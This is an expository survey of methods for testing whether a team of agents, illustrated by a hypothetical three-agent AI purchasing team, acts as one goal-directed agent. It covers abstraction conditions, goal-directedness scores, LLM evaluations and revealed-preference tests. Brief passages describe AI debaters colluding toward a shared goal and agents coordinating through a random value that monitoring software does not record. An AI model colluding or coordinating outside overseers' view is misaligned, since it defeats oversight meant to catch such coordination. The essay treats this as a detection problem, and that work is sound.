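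The summary must not lose information. Suppose the purchasing team always spends $9,000 in a month with a late delivery and $5,000 in any other month, but the one-agent model doesn't record deliveries. If late deliveries go from one month in ten to one in two, the team's average spending rises from $5,400 to $7,000. The single agent then seems to have adopted a new policy, although no team member has changed anything.

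The proof also seems to require that the single agent's view include everything the members respond to, a condition the proposition doesn't state. Take an actor-critic learner whose actor always takes the action with the highest prediction from the critic, and suppose the one-agent model leaves out the critic. The stated conditions hold, because the actor's rule never changes and the single agent's view contains nothing to summarise badly. Yet the single agent changes its choice whenever the rewards change enough, because the critic's predictions change with them. The same could happen in a purchasing team with three rigid members that all read a sales forecast, if the one-agent model omits the forecast and other software keeps updating it.

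This makes the proposition hard to use on language-model teams. As the previous section explained, a language model's policy stays fixed only if the tester defines it to cover everything the model reads. But then the one-agent model would have to keep every message and file distinct, and would hardly be simpler than the team. If the tester defines the policy more narrowly, it can change, and the proposition no longer applies. The proposition is therefore most useful for groups of simple scripts. Its converse doesn't hold, since members that all adapt may each be pursuing their own goals.

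### Treating countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how well a one-agent model can describe a large group. In it, 1,000 citizens are divided among five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and lose from the world's total. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world's total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. The interventions lower *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a publicity campaign might.

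The detailed model works out a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens. This can take a lot of computing, or, in the real world, the equilibrium may only be observable by waiting to see what happens. The simpler model has five agents, one per country, with utility functions of the same form as the citizens'. It extends an approach from *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), which replaces a slow simulation with a faster model trained on the results of interventions.

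In equilibrium, a country that acts as one agent pollutes by

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*,

where α reflects how much the country wants to pollute and δ how strongly it holds back as the world total rises. Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the interventions change α but not δ. They estimate δ first. For two of the voting rules, they do this by changing the preferences of other countries' citizens only and fitting a straight line to the country's response. They then train a neural network to predict every country's α from the changes to all 1,000 citizens, using 1,000 sampled interventions, and test it on another 500.

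They compare three voting rules.

- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), citizens report their preferences, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Payments between citizens make honest reporting the best strategy.
- Under median voting, each country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- Under random dictatorship, each country draws one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

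The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the result with no intervention, which for random dictatorship is averaged over draws.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | How the model compares with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | Error 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | Error 88.6% lower |
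| Random dictatorship | 4.645 | 5.077 | Error 9.3% higher |

Jørgensen and colleagues take the low errors for VCG and median voting as a sign that treating these countries as agents captures how the interventions affect pollution. For VCG, this is certain without simulation, because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of exactly the form the model assumes for the country. The one-agent-per-country model is therefore an exact abstraction, and the remaining error of 0.062 must come from imperfect training.

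### Would the simulation notice a country that is not an agent?

For median voting, the 88.6% is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the model could fit almost any predictable rule. Rearranging the equation for a country's pollution gives α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*), so choosing the right α for each country exactly reproduces any pollution levels that a deterministic rule produces.

Suppose two countries both have δ = 0.1, and some rule sets their pollution at 3 and 2. The total is 5, so α must be 2 × (3 + 0.5) = 7 for the first country and 2 × (2 + 0.5) = 5 for the second. After a tax, the rule sets pollution at 1 and 4. The total is still 5, so α values of 3 and 9 fit perfectly. Any other δ that keeps the equilibrium well defined would also allow a perfect fit, so we can't tell from the final error whether δ was right or stayed constant.

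The test's 500 new interventions do exclude some rules. If pollution levels came from a list of random numbers, the network could fit its training cases but not the new ones. However, the test would not exclude a simple rule that has nothing to do with what a country wants. Suppose France's pollution depended only on how heavily Brazil taxed its own citizens. The network could easily learn this rule, and it would represent France as an agent whose preference for pollution changes with Brazilian taxes.

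ω can do this because it uses the changes to all the citizens to compute each country's α. The formal definition would forbid this if each country's preferences were a separate variable, because ω must translate each variable using only the variables aligned with it. But the simulation puts all the preferences into one variable, so the restriction has no effect. Jørgensen and colleagues chose not to restrict ω further in the definition because they held that the right restrictions depend on the application.

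Researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks have run into the same difficulty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. They achieved a perfect match even with language models that couldn't do the task because their weights were still random.

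Restricting the mapping helps but doesn't solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even a linear mapping can find a feature that a network doesn't use. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is plural, and also happens to record the subject's gender. A mapping can combine the record of gender with the part that controls the verb. Changing the combined feature from masculine to feminine then turns "is" into "are", as if the model chose verbs by gender. They found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

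A tester could make a similar mistake with the purchasing team. Suppose a log records the budget rule but no member reads it, and the tester combines the log and the planner's list into one variable called "the team's view of its budget". Copying this variable from a month under one rule to a month under another would change spending, but only because the variable includes the planner's list.

The random dictator result also has little to do with agency. Once a country has drawn its citizen, it behaves exactly like a single agent with that person's utility function. In this respect, it is more like one agent than is a country that takes the median of hundreds of votes. The model fails because it has no information about which citizen the country drew. The formal condition compares probabilities, so a one-agent model with randomly drawn preferences might still satisfy it, but the simulation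 scores a single prediction against a single draw. The simulation therefore separates predictable voting rules from random ones better than it separates agents from non-agents.

Jørgensen and colleagues present their test as a proof of concept, and it could easily be made more demanding. The network could work out each country's α from that country's citizens alone, which would generally catch the France and Brazil rule. A second network could predict pollution directly from the taxes, with no agents in between, to show whether the agents add anything. Including a voting rule that is predictable but plainly serves no goal would also help.

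The way they estimate δ allows a more direct test of whether a country acts as one agent. If it does, and only foreigners' preferences change, its α should stay the same and its pollution should follow a single straight line as the world total changes. This holds exactly under VCG but can hold only approximately under median voting, because a different citizen may become the median voter as the total changes. Jørgensen and colleagues don't report how good the fit is, but it would be better evidence of whether the country acts as one agent than the 88.6% is.

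### Applying the condition to language-model teams

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest two uses for their framework with language models. The first is to check AI debates, in which two models argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. Debate would no longer be a safeguard if the debaters pursued a shared goal instead of opposing each other, and results like Proposition 16 might one day help to rule out such collusion. The second is to examine networks of agents that interact through messages, shared memory or a shared environment, to find out whether they act as one agent and what they seem to be optimising.

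They consider simulated reinforcement-learning agents a natural first test case. These agents rarely play exact best responses, but the framework allows weaker standards, such as choosing a nearly optimal policy. To keep the models small, a tester could treat each agent's whole policy as a single move in a larger game. A more serious limitation is that the framework describes the strategies agents settle on, but learning agents can cycle through strategies without settling.

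As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the condition on a team of language-model agents. A first attempt could be fairly simple, as the purchasing team example shows. The manager would choose the summary (total approved spending), the goal (money next month) and the list of budget rules before the experiment starts. Each rule would be the same in both models, so the manager wouldn't need to train a mapping or adjust α afterwards.

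The manager could also check that the test can fail by running a scripted team that spends $10,000 every month. This team would match the single agent under the present rule, but its spending would differ from the agent's by $10,000 when unspent money carries over and by $4,000 when the target is $6,000.

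## How goal-directed is the group, and towards what?

Suppose a purchasing team adjusts its spending correctly to the budget rule in four months out of five and gets it exactly wrong in the fifth. A yes-or-no test must count this as a pass or a fail, which loses most of the information. Several researchers have therefore proposed scores that measure how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by assuming something else, such as a fixed habit or chance.

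### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, that the system is a device or that it is an agent. A device reacts to its immediate inputs by a fixed rule, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. The observer gives each explanation a prior probability of one half, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the observed behaviour.

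One experiment compared two explanations of how a triangle moves around a small grid containing walls and four balloons. The device explanation is that the triangle follows some rule that picks its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. The agent explanation is that it is heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation fitted much better. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The agent explanation also fitted better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. Neither explanation fitted a hundred random moves well, but the calculation still gave the device explanation a probability of 92%.

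For the purchasing team, the device explanation would be a habit such as "spend whatever is left in the last week of the month". The result depends on which habits and goals the observer thinks to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming the system has a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. MEG does not compare the goal with habit.

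A goal alone doesn't yield a prediction, because agents can be more or less good at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average level of utility that an agent could attain. For each level, they take the policy that attains it but is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

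p(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*u*(*a*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*a*′, *s*)),

where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over all available actions *a*′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably.

The score uses whichever β predicts the real behaviour best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)].

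Here *n* is the number of available actions, so ln(1/*n*) is the log-probability of each action when choosing uniformly at random. The average is over the situations the system meets and the actions it actually takes. If the system makes several decisions, their terms are summed.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, equally often, and steps to one side. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If it steps towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives the correct side a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for chance, so MEG is 0.19. If the mouse always steps towards the cheese, the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly and MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. Each of this mouse's steps is twice as probable under the assumed goal as under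 chance. For the 80% mouse, steps are about 1.2 times as probable on (geometric) average.

To find β, the tester starts with a guess and compares the average utility of the modelled policy with that of the real one. The tester raises β if the real policy does better and lowers it if the real policy does worse, until the two match. For the 80% mouse, they match at an average utility of 0.6. When there are several decisions in sequence, the tester works backwards from the last one, so that the value of each action includes what it makes possible later. The tester must be able to run different policies in the environment, so a manager who has only the ledgers can't compute the score.

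### What the score does and doesn't reward

MEG is 0 for a system that acts at random. Its maximum is ln *n* for each decision, which a system reaches if there is only one best action and it always takes it. Multiplying every utility by the same number, or adding a constant, doesn't change MEG.

A constant utility function scores 0 for any policy, and so does a goal the system can't affect. But a trivial goal about the system's own actions, such as "spend exactly $10,000", can get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about outcomes, not about the system's actions.

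Two other features of the score could mislead someone testing a group. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it, because both patterns are equally unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign when a system does worse than chance, though they don't do so. Scores also tend to grow with the number of decisions. If two mice in separate cages each go for their own cheese 80% of the time, the pair scores 0.39 for the goal of maximizing their total cheese, even though neither mouse knows the other exists. So a tester should always compare a team's score with its members' separate scores.

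### Scoring the purchasing team

The manager could apply MEG to the purchasing team as follows, using invented figures. The team can spend any multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $10,000, so it has eleven options and the maximum score is ln 11 = 2.40. The candidate goal is to have as much money as possible next month.

If the manager observes only months under the present rule, a team that spends $10,000 out of habit scores the full 2.40, because a team with that goal would do the same. If the manager instead announces the carry-over rule in half the months and includes the rule in the description of each situation, the habitual team ends up with $10,000 under either rule. A team spending at random would end up with an average of $5,000 under the present rule and $15,000 under the carry-over rule, or $10,000 overall. The habitual team does no better than this, so the best-fitting β and the score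 are both 0.

| Team | Score under the present rule only | Score under both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Always spends $10,000 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Always spends the best amount | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Spends the best amount 80% of the time and the worst amount 20% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measures it. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish real goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour, but leave this to future work.

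### A goal that shows only in the pair

A joint policy can score well even when every member's policy scores 0. In a constructed example, two agents, A and B, each play 0 or 1. A task bit *S* and a shared random bit *R* are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A plays *R*. B plays *R* xor *S*, so it copies *R* if *S* is 0 and plays the opposite if *S* is 1. The group is rewarded if the two choices match when *S* is 0 and differ when *S* is 1, so these policies earn the reward every time.

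A tester who sees *S* but not *R* finds that A and B each play 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever *S* is. Each agent looks random on its own, so each scores 0 for any goal. Together, they play only the two winning combinations out of the four possible, each half the time. If the pair is assumed to pursue the goal, each winning combination has a probability of ½, compared with ¼ by chance, so the joint policy scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. The maximum for four options is ln 4 = 1.39, but the pair can't reach it, because the goal doesn't determine which of the two winning combinations to play.

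If the tester also sees *R*, each member's behaviour makes sense on its own. Given what B does, the group gets its reward only if A plays *R*, and A always plays *R*.

| What the tester sees | Score of A | Score of B | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* only | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| *S* and *R* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The agents do the same thing in both rows. An observer who never sees *R* would conclude that only the pair has the goal, while one who sees *R* could attribute the goal to each agent. Language-model agents could easily share something like *R*, such as a random number in a file that the monitoring software doesn't record.

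The example also shows that a joint score proves little without interventions. A and B might be two-line scripts that contain nothing about payment. If the tester reverses the payment rule half the time and tells them, but their behavior doesn't change, they will win only half the time and the pair's score will fall to 0.

### Large action spaces and unknown goals

Real teams have far more than four joint actions. If three agents each write a 100-word message using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^1200 possible combinations. No goal would predict the exact wording. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be impractical to compute for large problems, and that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. A tester can use a coarser description of the team's behavior, such as total spending, but the score depends on which description the tester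 chooses.

The tester may also not know what goal to look for. They can then take the highest MEG score over a class of utility functions, such as those a neural network can represent. The search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues ran a small test on a grid where an agent tries to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards 0, both for the true goal and for the best goal the search could find.

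They then enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four in each direction. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, as if it wanted only those squares. Searching for the best-fitting goal can therefore return a narrower goal than the system has. Similarly, a manager might conclude that the purchasing team wants exactly $10,000 next month when it would accept more.

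One of their theorems makes the search easier. If a team's actions can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, the team scores at least as high for the best-fitting goal about the nearer outcome as it does for the best-fitting goal about the distant one. The manager can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal in next month's money, provided the team can affect later outcomes only through that money. The theorem doesn't show whether the team wants the money for its own sake.

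Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without specifying a goal. Their score is the ratio of a policy's probabilities under two ways of generating policies, for example picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, versus picking a policy at random. They train a classifier to estimate this ratio. In simple simulated environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed where it was, which goal-directed policies did less often. They also tried a version on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, training some copies on a single random token (a word or piece of a word) in each text and others on every token. Their classifier could use the models' internal activity to distinguish the two groups, even on a new dataset. This is weak evidence about goals,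 because a model that learns from fewer tokens does not necessarily pursue anything more single-mindedly. Nobody appears to have applied the ratio to a team of agents.

### Separating skill from motivation

A low score can mean that a system isn't trying, or that it is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

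goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

Suppose a model builds a tower 17 cm high. Building at random would give 15 cm on average, and the model is skilled enough to reach 18 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it builds as high as it can.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, but the readings have a typical error of 10%. To estimate ability, they first ask the model only to find the height of a single block and record its error. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower task by an agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

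Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. None was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

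Goal-directedness differed from performance in another task, where models had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height. The environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as when building was their only task. Two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building alone but no better than the rest at the full task, so they scored lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability. Newer models have since replaced all eight that were tested, so the method now matters more than the ranking.

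When this method is applied to a team, a shortfall may also come from poor coordination. Three capable, motivated agents can still do badly if the buyer misreads the planner's lists. The tests also measured only the goal stated in the instructions, but nobody gave the purchasing team its suspected goal. The manager could get around both problems by instructing a copy of the team to maximise next month's money. The copy has the same coordination problems, so they largely cancel out when the two teams are compared. If random spending averages $5,000, the uninstructed team $8,000 and the instructed team $9,000, the ratio of the two teams' gains over random spending is (8 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0.75.

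Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that testers should look inside the model as well as at its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, find its way across grids. It made more mistakes on bigger grids and on grids with more walls, which a tester who scored only behaviour could mistake for weaker commitment to the goal. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The distraction was small, since only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but a tester searching for hidden goals might well report that the model had a goal of collecting keys.

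Arghal and colleagues could also recover a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This kind of check can distinguish a model that isn't pursuing the goal from one that represents the goal in the wrong place. In a team, some of the equivalent information is in messages and shared files, which are easier to read than internal activity.

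### Is a goal only in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On their view, a score such as MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

They argue, in part, that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A purchasing team that spends its whole budget might want money, to avoid a cut, or to please whoever reads the ledger. A tester can separate some of these goals by finding a situation where they lead to different actions. To separate the first two, for example, the manager could offer a larger budget to teams that first accept a cut. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every situation the tester can create, choosing between them doesn't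 change the predictions for those situations, though it could still matter in situations nobody has tried.

Their other main argument concerns groups directly. They imagine two mice that choose simultaneously, each taking account of what the other will do. The causal graph then contains a loop, and working out what rational mice would do requires game theory, with calculations that grow exponentially with the number of options. This is a serious problem for scoring each mouse separately while both keep adapting. Scoring the joint policy avoids it, because a single decision-maker choosing for both mice has no one else to anticipate, though it has a larger set of actions to choose from. Applying MEG to a joint policy is also an informal extension, since MEG is another of the definitions that Jørgensen and colleagues note don't formally cover groups.

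Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task it had learned. This is weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues, who read a model's activity while it was working on a known task.

In practice, the disagreement is smaller than the title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful heuristics if researchers use them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. Safety work may need no more than that. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which concerns human override of AI systems, requires only that an agent's behaviour be well approximated by maximising some objective, whatever its origin. Its calculations need further assumptions, including that the agent weighs risks consistently,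 and a high MEG score wouldn't establish those.

### Where does the group end?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that any judgement about agency depends on a "reference frame" made up of four arbitrary choices: where the system's boundary lies, which variables identify the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper illustrates the boundary problem with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

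The parity example partly supports them, because the members' scores depend on what the tester can see. But two testers who see the same things and consider the same goal will calculate the same scores, so the result is relative but not a matter of opinion. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this view of its own definition of an agent, treating the observer's choices as part of specifying the model and comparing systems only when those choices match. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive power as a possible criterion.

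For a team of AI agents, where to draw the boundary is often the hardest of the four choices. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* counts the human user who sets the task and approves actions as part of the system, and places other people and other AI systems in the environment. Under that approach, the purchasing team might include its manager. But if the manager is inside the boundary, the budget rule is part of the group's own policy, and replacing it changes the group instead of testing it. A test of whether the three AI agents protect their budget therefore has to place the manager outside the boundary.

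The boundary can also be too wide. Suppose the planner and the buyer each behave the same way under every budget rule, while the checker approves whatever amount will leave the most money next month. The whole team would get a high score, but the manager could predict its spending just as well by treating the checker as an agent and the other two as scripts. Scoring every subset of the team, as well as the whole team, would reveal this. The manager could then draw the boundary around the smallest subset that can be treated as the agent without making predictions of the team's response to new budget rules less accurate.

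## Does the group choose as if it had one set of preferences?

To score a team for goal-directedness, the manager usually needs a goal to test, and may not have one. Economists have a way to test instead whether any consistent set of preferences could have produced the team's choices. If none could, the manager can stop guessing at goals, because no single ranking of the things the team buys will explain what it bought.

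### Revealed preference

The method infers preferences from choices among affordable options. If the purchasing team buys one bundle of supplies when it could have afforded another, its choice shows that it likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have left money over, the team strictly prefers the one it bought, because it could have had the other bundle and a little more of everything.

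Suppose the laboratory uses only reagents and filters, and the team spends exactly $10,000 a month. Between March and April the two prices swap.

| Month | Price of reagents | Price of filters | Boxes bought (reagents, filters) | Cost | Cost of the other month's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $2,000 | $1,000 | (4, 2) | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| April | $1,000 | $2,000 | (2, 4) | $10,000 | $8,000 |

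In both March and April, the team could have had the other month's bundle with $2,000 left over. Its March choice therefore implies that it strictly prefers March's bundle, while its April choice implies that it strictly prefers April's, so no consistent set of preferences can explain both choices.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such cycles, including longer ones. Write *x*ₜ for the bundle the team buys at prices *p*ₜ, and *p*ₜ·*x* for the cost of bundle *x* at those prices. Bundle *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ if *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ, and these comparisons can form chains. GARP requires that if a chain leads from *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ, then *x*ₜ was not cheaper than *x*ₛ when the team bought *x*ₛ, or *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ. Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that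 a standard algorithm checks *N* purchases in roughly *N*³ steps, so even a thousand purchases are manageable.

### Afriat's theorem

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave, increasing utility function explains all of them. Andrews (2026) infers from this in *Revealed Rationality* that if an AI system's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same choices can show that it wasn't maximising a utility function. Andrews also notes that the tester needs no correct answers to compare the choices with.

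Because the utility function must increase with the amount bought, the theorem excludes the constant utility function that makes every policy a best response.

The proof turns on a set of inequalities. The choices satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers *u*ₜ (the utility of each purchase) and λₜ > 0 (roughly, the value of extra money at the time) such that, for every pair of purchases,

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

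For March and April, with money in thousands, this gives

*u*(April) − *u*(March) ≤ −2λ(March) and *u*(March) − *u*(April) ≤ −2λ(April).

Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(March) + λ(April)), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Now suppose the team had bought (2, 6) in March and (6, 2) in April. In each month, the bundle it bought cost $10,000 and the other month's bundle would have cost $14,000. The inequalities hold with both utilities at 0 and both λs at 1, and the theorem then gives a utility function equal to the smaller of 2*r* + *f* and *r* + 2*f*, where *r* is the number of boxes of reagents and *f* the number of boxes of filters. Many other functions would also fit these two purchases, so passing the test doesn't identify the team's actual preferences.

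### How inconsistent is it?

Real teams make mistakes, so testers usually want to measure how inconsistent the choices are. Afriat's efficiency index does this by shrinking the budgets until the cycle disappears. For a fraction *e*, the tester counts a bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most *e* times what the team spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the choices are consistent. In the example, the other bundle always costs 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8.

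Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the team. A trader who bought April's bundle at March prices for $8,000 and sold it to the team in April for $10,000 would make $2,000. Buying March's bundle at April prices and selling it to the team in March would make another $2,000. The total of $4,000 is 20% of the $20,000 the team spent.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose that in May both supplies cost $1,000 a box, and the team buys ten boxes of filters and no reagents. The March bundle would have cost only $6,000 in May, so the May purchase reveals that the team strictly prefers the ten boxes of filters. But those ten boxes would have cost exactly $10,000 in March, so the March purchase reveals that the team likes the March bundle at least as much as the filters, which creates a cycle. Shrinking the March budget by even a dollar makes the ten boxes unaffordable and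 removes the cycle, so Afriat's index is 1, a perfect score.

Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids such ties with probability one. The proof assumes that the buyer spends the whole budget and that each choice depends only on its own prices and budget. A team that remembers last month's order breaks the second assumption, so the manager should use a fresh copy of the team for every purchase.

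### Consistent members, inconsistent group

The manager can't predict the result by testing the members. Suppose they choose among suppliers A, B and C by majority vote.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A | B | C |
| Buyer | B | C | A |
| Checker | C | A | B |

Suppose three agents each have a consistent ranking of suppliers A, B and C. The group can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. If it votes on two suppliers and then votes between the winner and the third, the supplier left until last always wins. The order in which suppliers appear in the message channel could then decide the purchase. If the agents ranked independently and all six orders were equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce such a cycle. Copies of one model will often rank options alike, which makes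 cycles rarer.

The same thing can happen with beliefs. Suppose the team should place an order if and only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair.

| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Should we order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer | Yes | No | No |
| Checker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority also rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved in 2002 that no rule for combining judgements always avoids it if the rule accepts any consistent set of individual judgements and treats all members and all propositions alike. The team could avoid the dilemma by voting only on reliability and price and deducing the decision from those votes, but it would then place an order that two of its three members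 oppose. This is one reason to think that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, and may need to for the group to stay consistent.

Teams of language models often have another model combine their members' preferences instead of taking a vote. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models the same sets of members' preferences, chosen so that two reasonable rules for combining them would recommend different options. In one experiment, the share of choices that fitted one of the rules ranged from 27% to 61% depending on the model. Replacing the model that combines the preferences can therefore change what the group seems to prefer even when the members' preferences stay the same, so the manager should keep that model fixed throughout a test.

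### Consistent group, inconsistent members

A group can also be more consistent than its members. Many animals are swayed by decoys. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* gives the example of honeybees and hummingbirds, which may start to prefer one of two equally tempting sources of nectar when a third, worse source appears.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, looked for this effect in *Temnothorax* ants, which live in small cavities and move together when they lose their nest. They offered the ants a difficult choice between two nest sites, sometimes adding an unattractive decoy. Ants tested alone changed their preference between the two sites depending on the decoy they had met, while whole colonies kept the same preference with or without it. An ant that picks A over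 B, but B over A when a decoy is present, produces the same kind of cycle as the purchasing team did in March and April.

Later work suggests how colonies do this. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) timed ants choosing between a good nest and a poor one. Lone ants took longer with two nests available than with one, as expected if they were comparing the nests, while colonies were faster with two. In a colony, each scout typically assesses a single site and recruits nestmates more readily the better it is. The better site therefore gains recruits faster, and few ants make the comparison that a decoy distorts.

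Colonies moved into the poor nest in about 18% of these choices and lone ants in about 16%, so the colonies weren't more accurate here. Their advantage appeared with four good and four poor nests, when lone ants came closer to choosing at random. Sasaki and colleagues caution that workers rarely choose a home alone and did not evolve to do so. A language model instructed to act as one of three purchasing agents may likewise look less consistent when tested alone than it is in its usual role.

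A purchasing team could copy the colony's design. Each agent would score one supplier without seeing the others, and the team would buy from the supplier with the highest score. If the scores didn't vary much from run to run, adding a bad supplier could not reverse the ranking of two good ones. This would make the team consistent, but a tester would still need separate evidence that it has a goal.

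### What a pass is worth

Some sets of budgets can't reveal inconsistent choices. If prices never change, six months of ledgers will satisfy GARP whatever the team bought, because a bundle bought in one month is affordable only in months with at least as large a budget.

Even the March and April prices make a weak test. A team that divided its $10,000 at random, with every split equally likely and part-boxes allowed, would violate GARP only if it spent more than two-thirds of the money on reagents in March and more than two-thirds on filters in April. The chance of both is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so random spending passes 89% of the time. Its average efficiency index is 0.98, so a high score on this test can easily come from chance. With ten independent purchases at each set of prices, random spending passes only about 3% of the time.

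A standard measure of the test's power, proposed by the economist Stephen Bronars in 1987, is the probability that random choices fail the test. Anyone reporting that a team is consistent should report this probability too. The manager can raise it by making the budgets cross near the bundles the team tends to buy.

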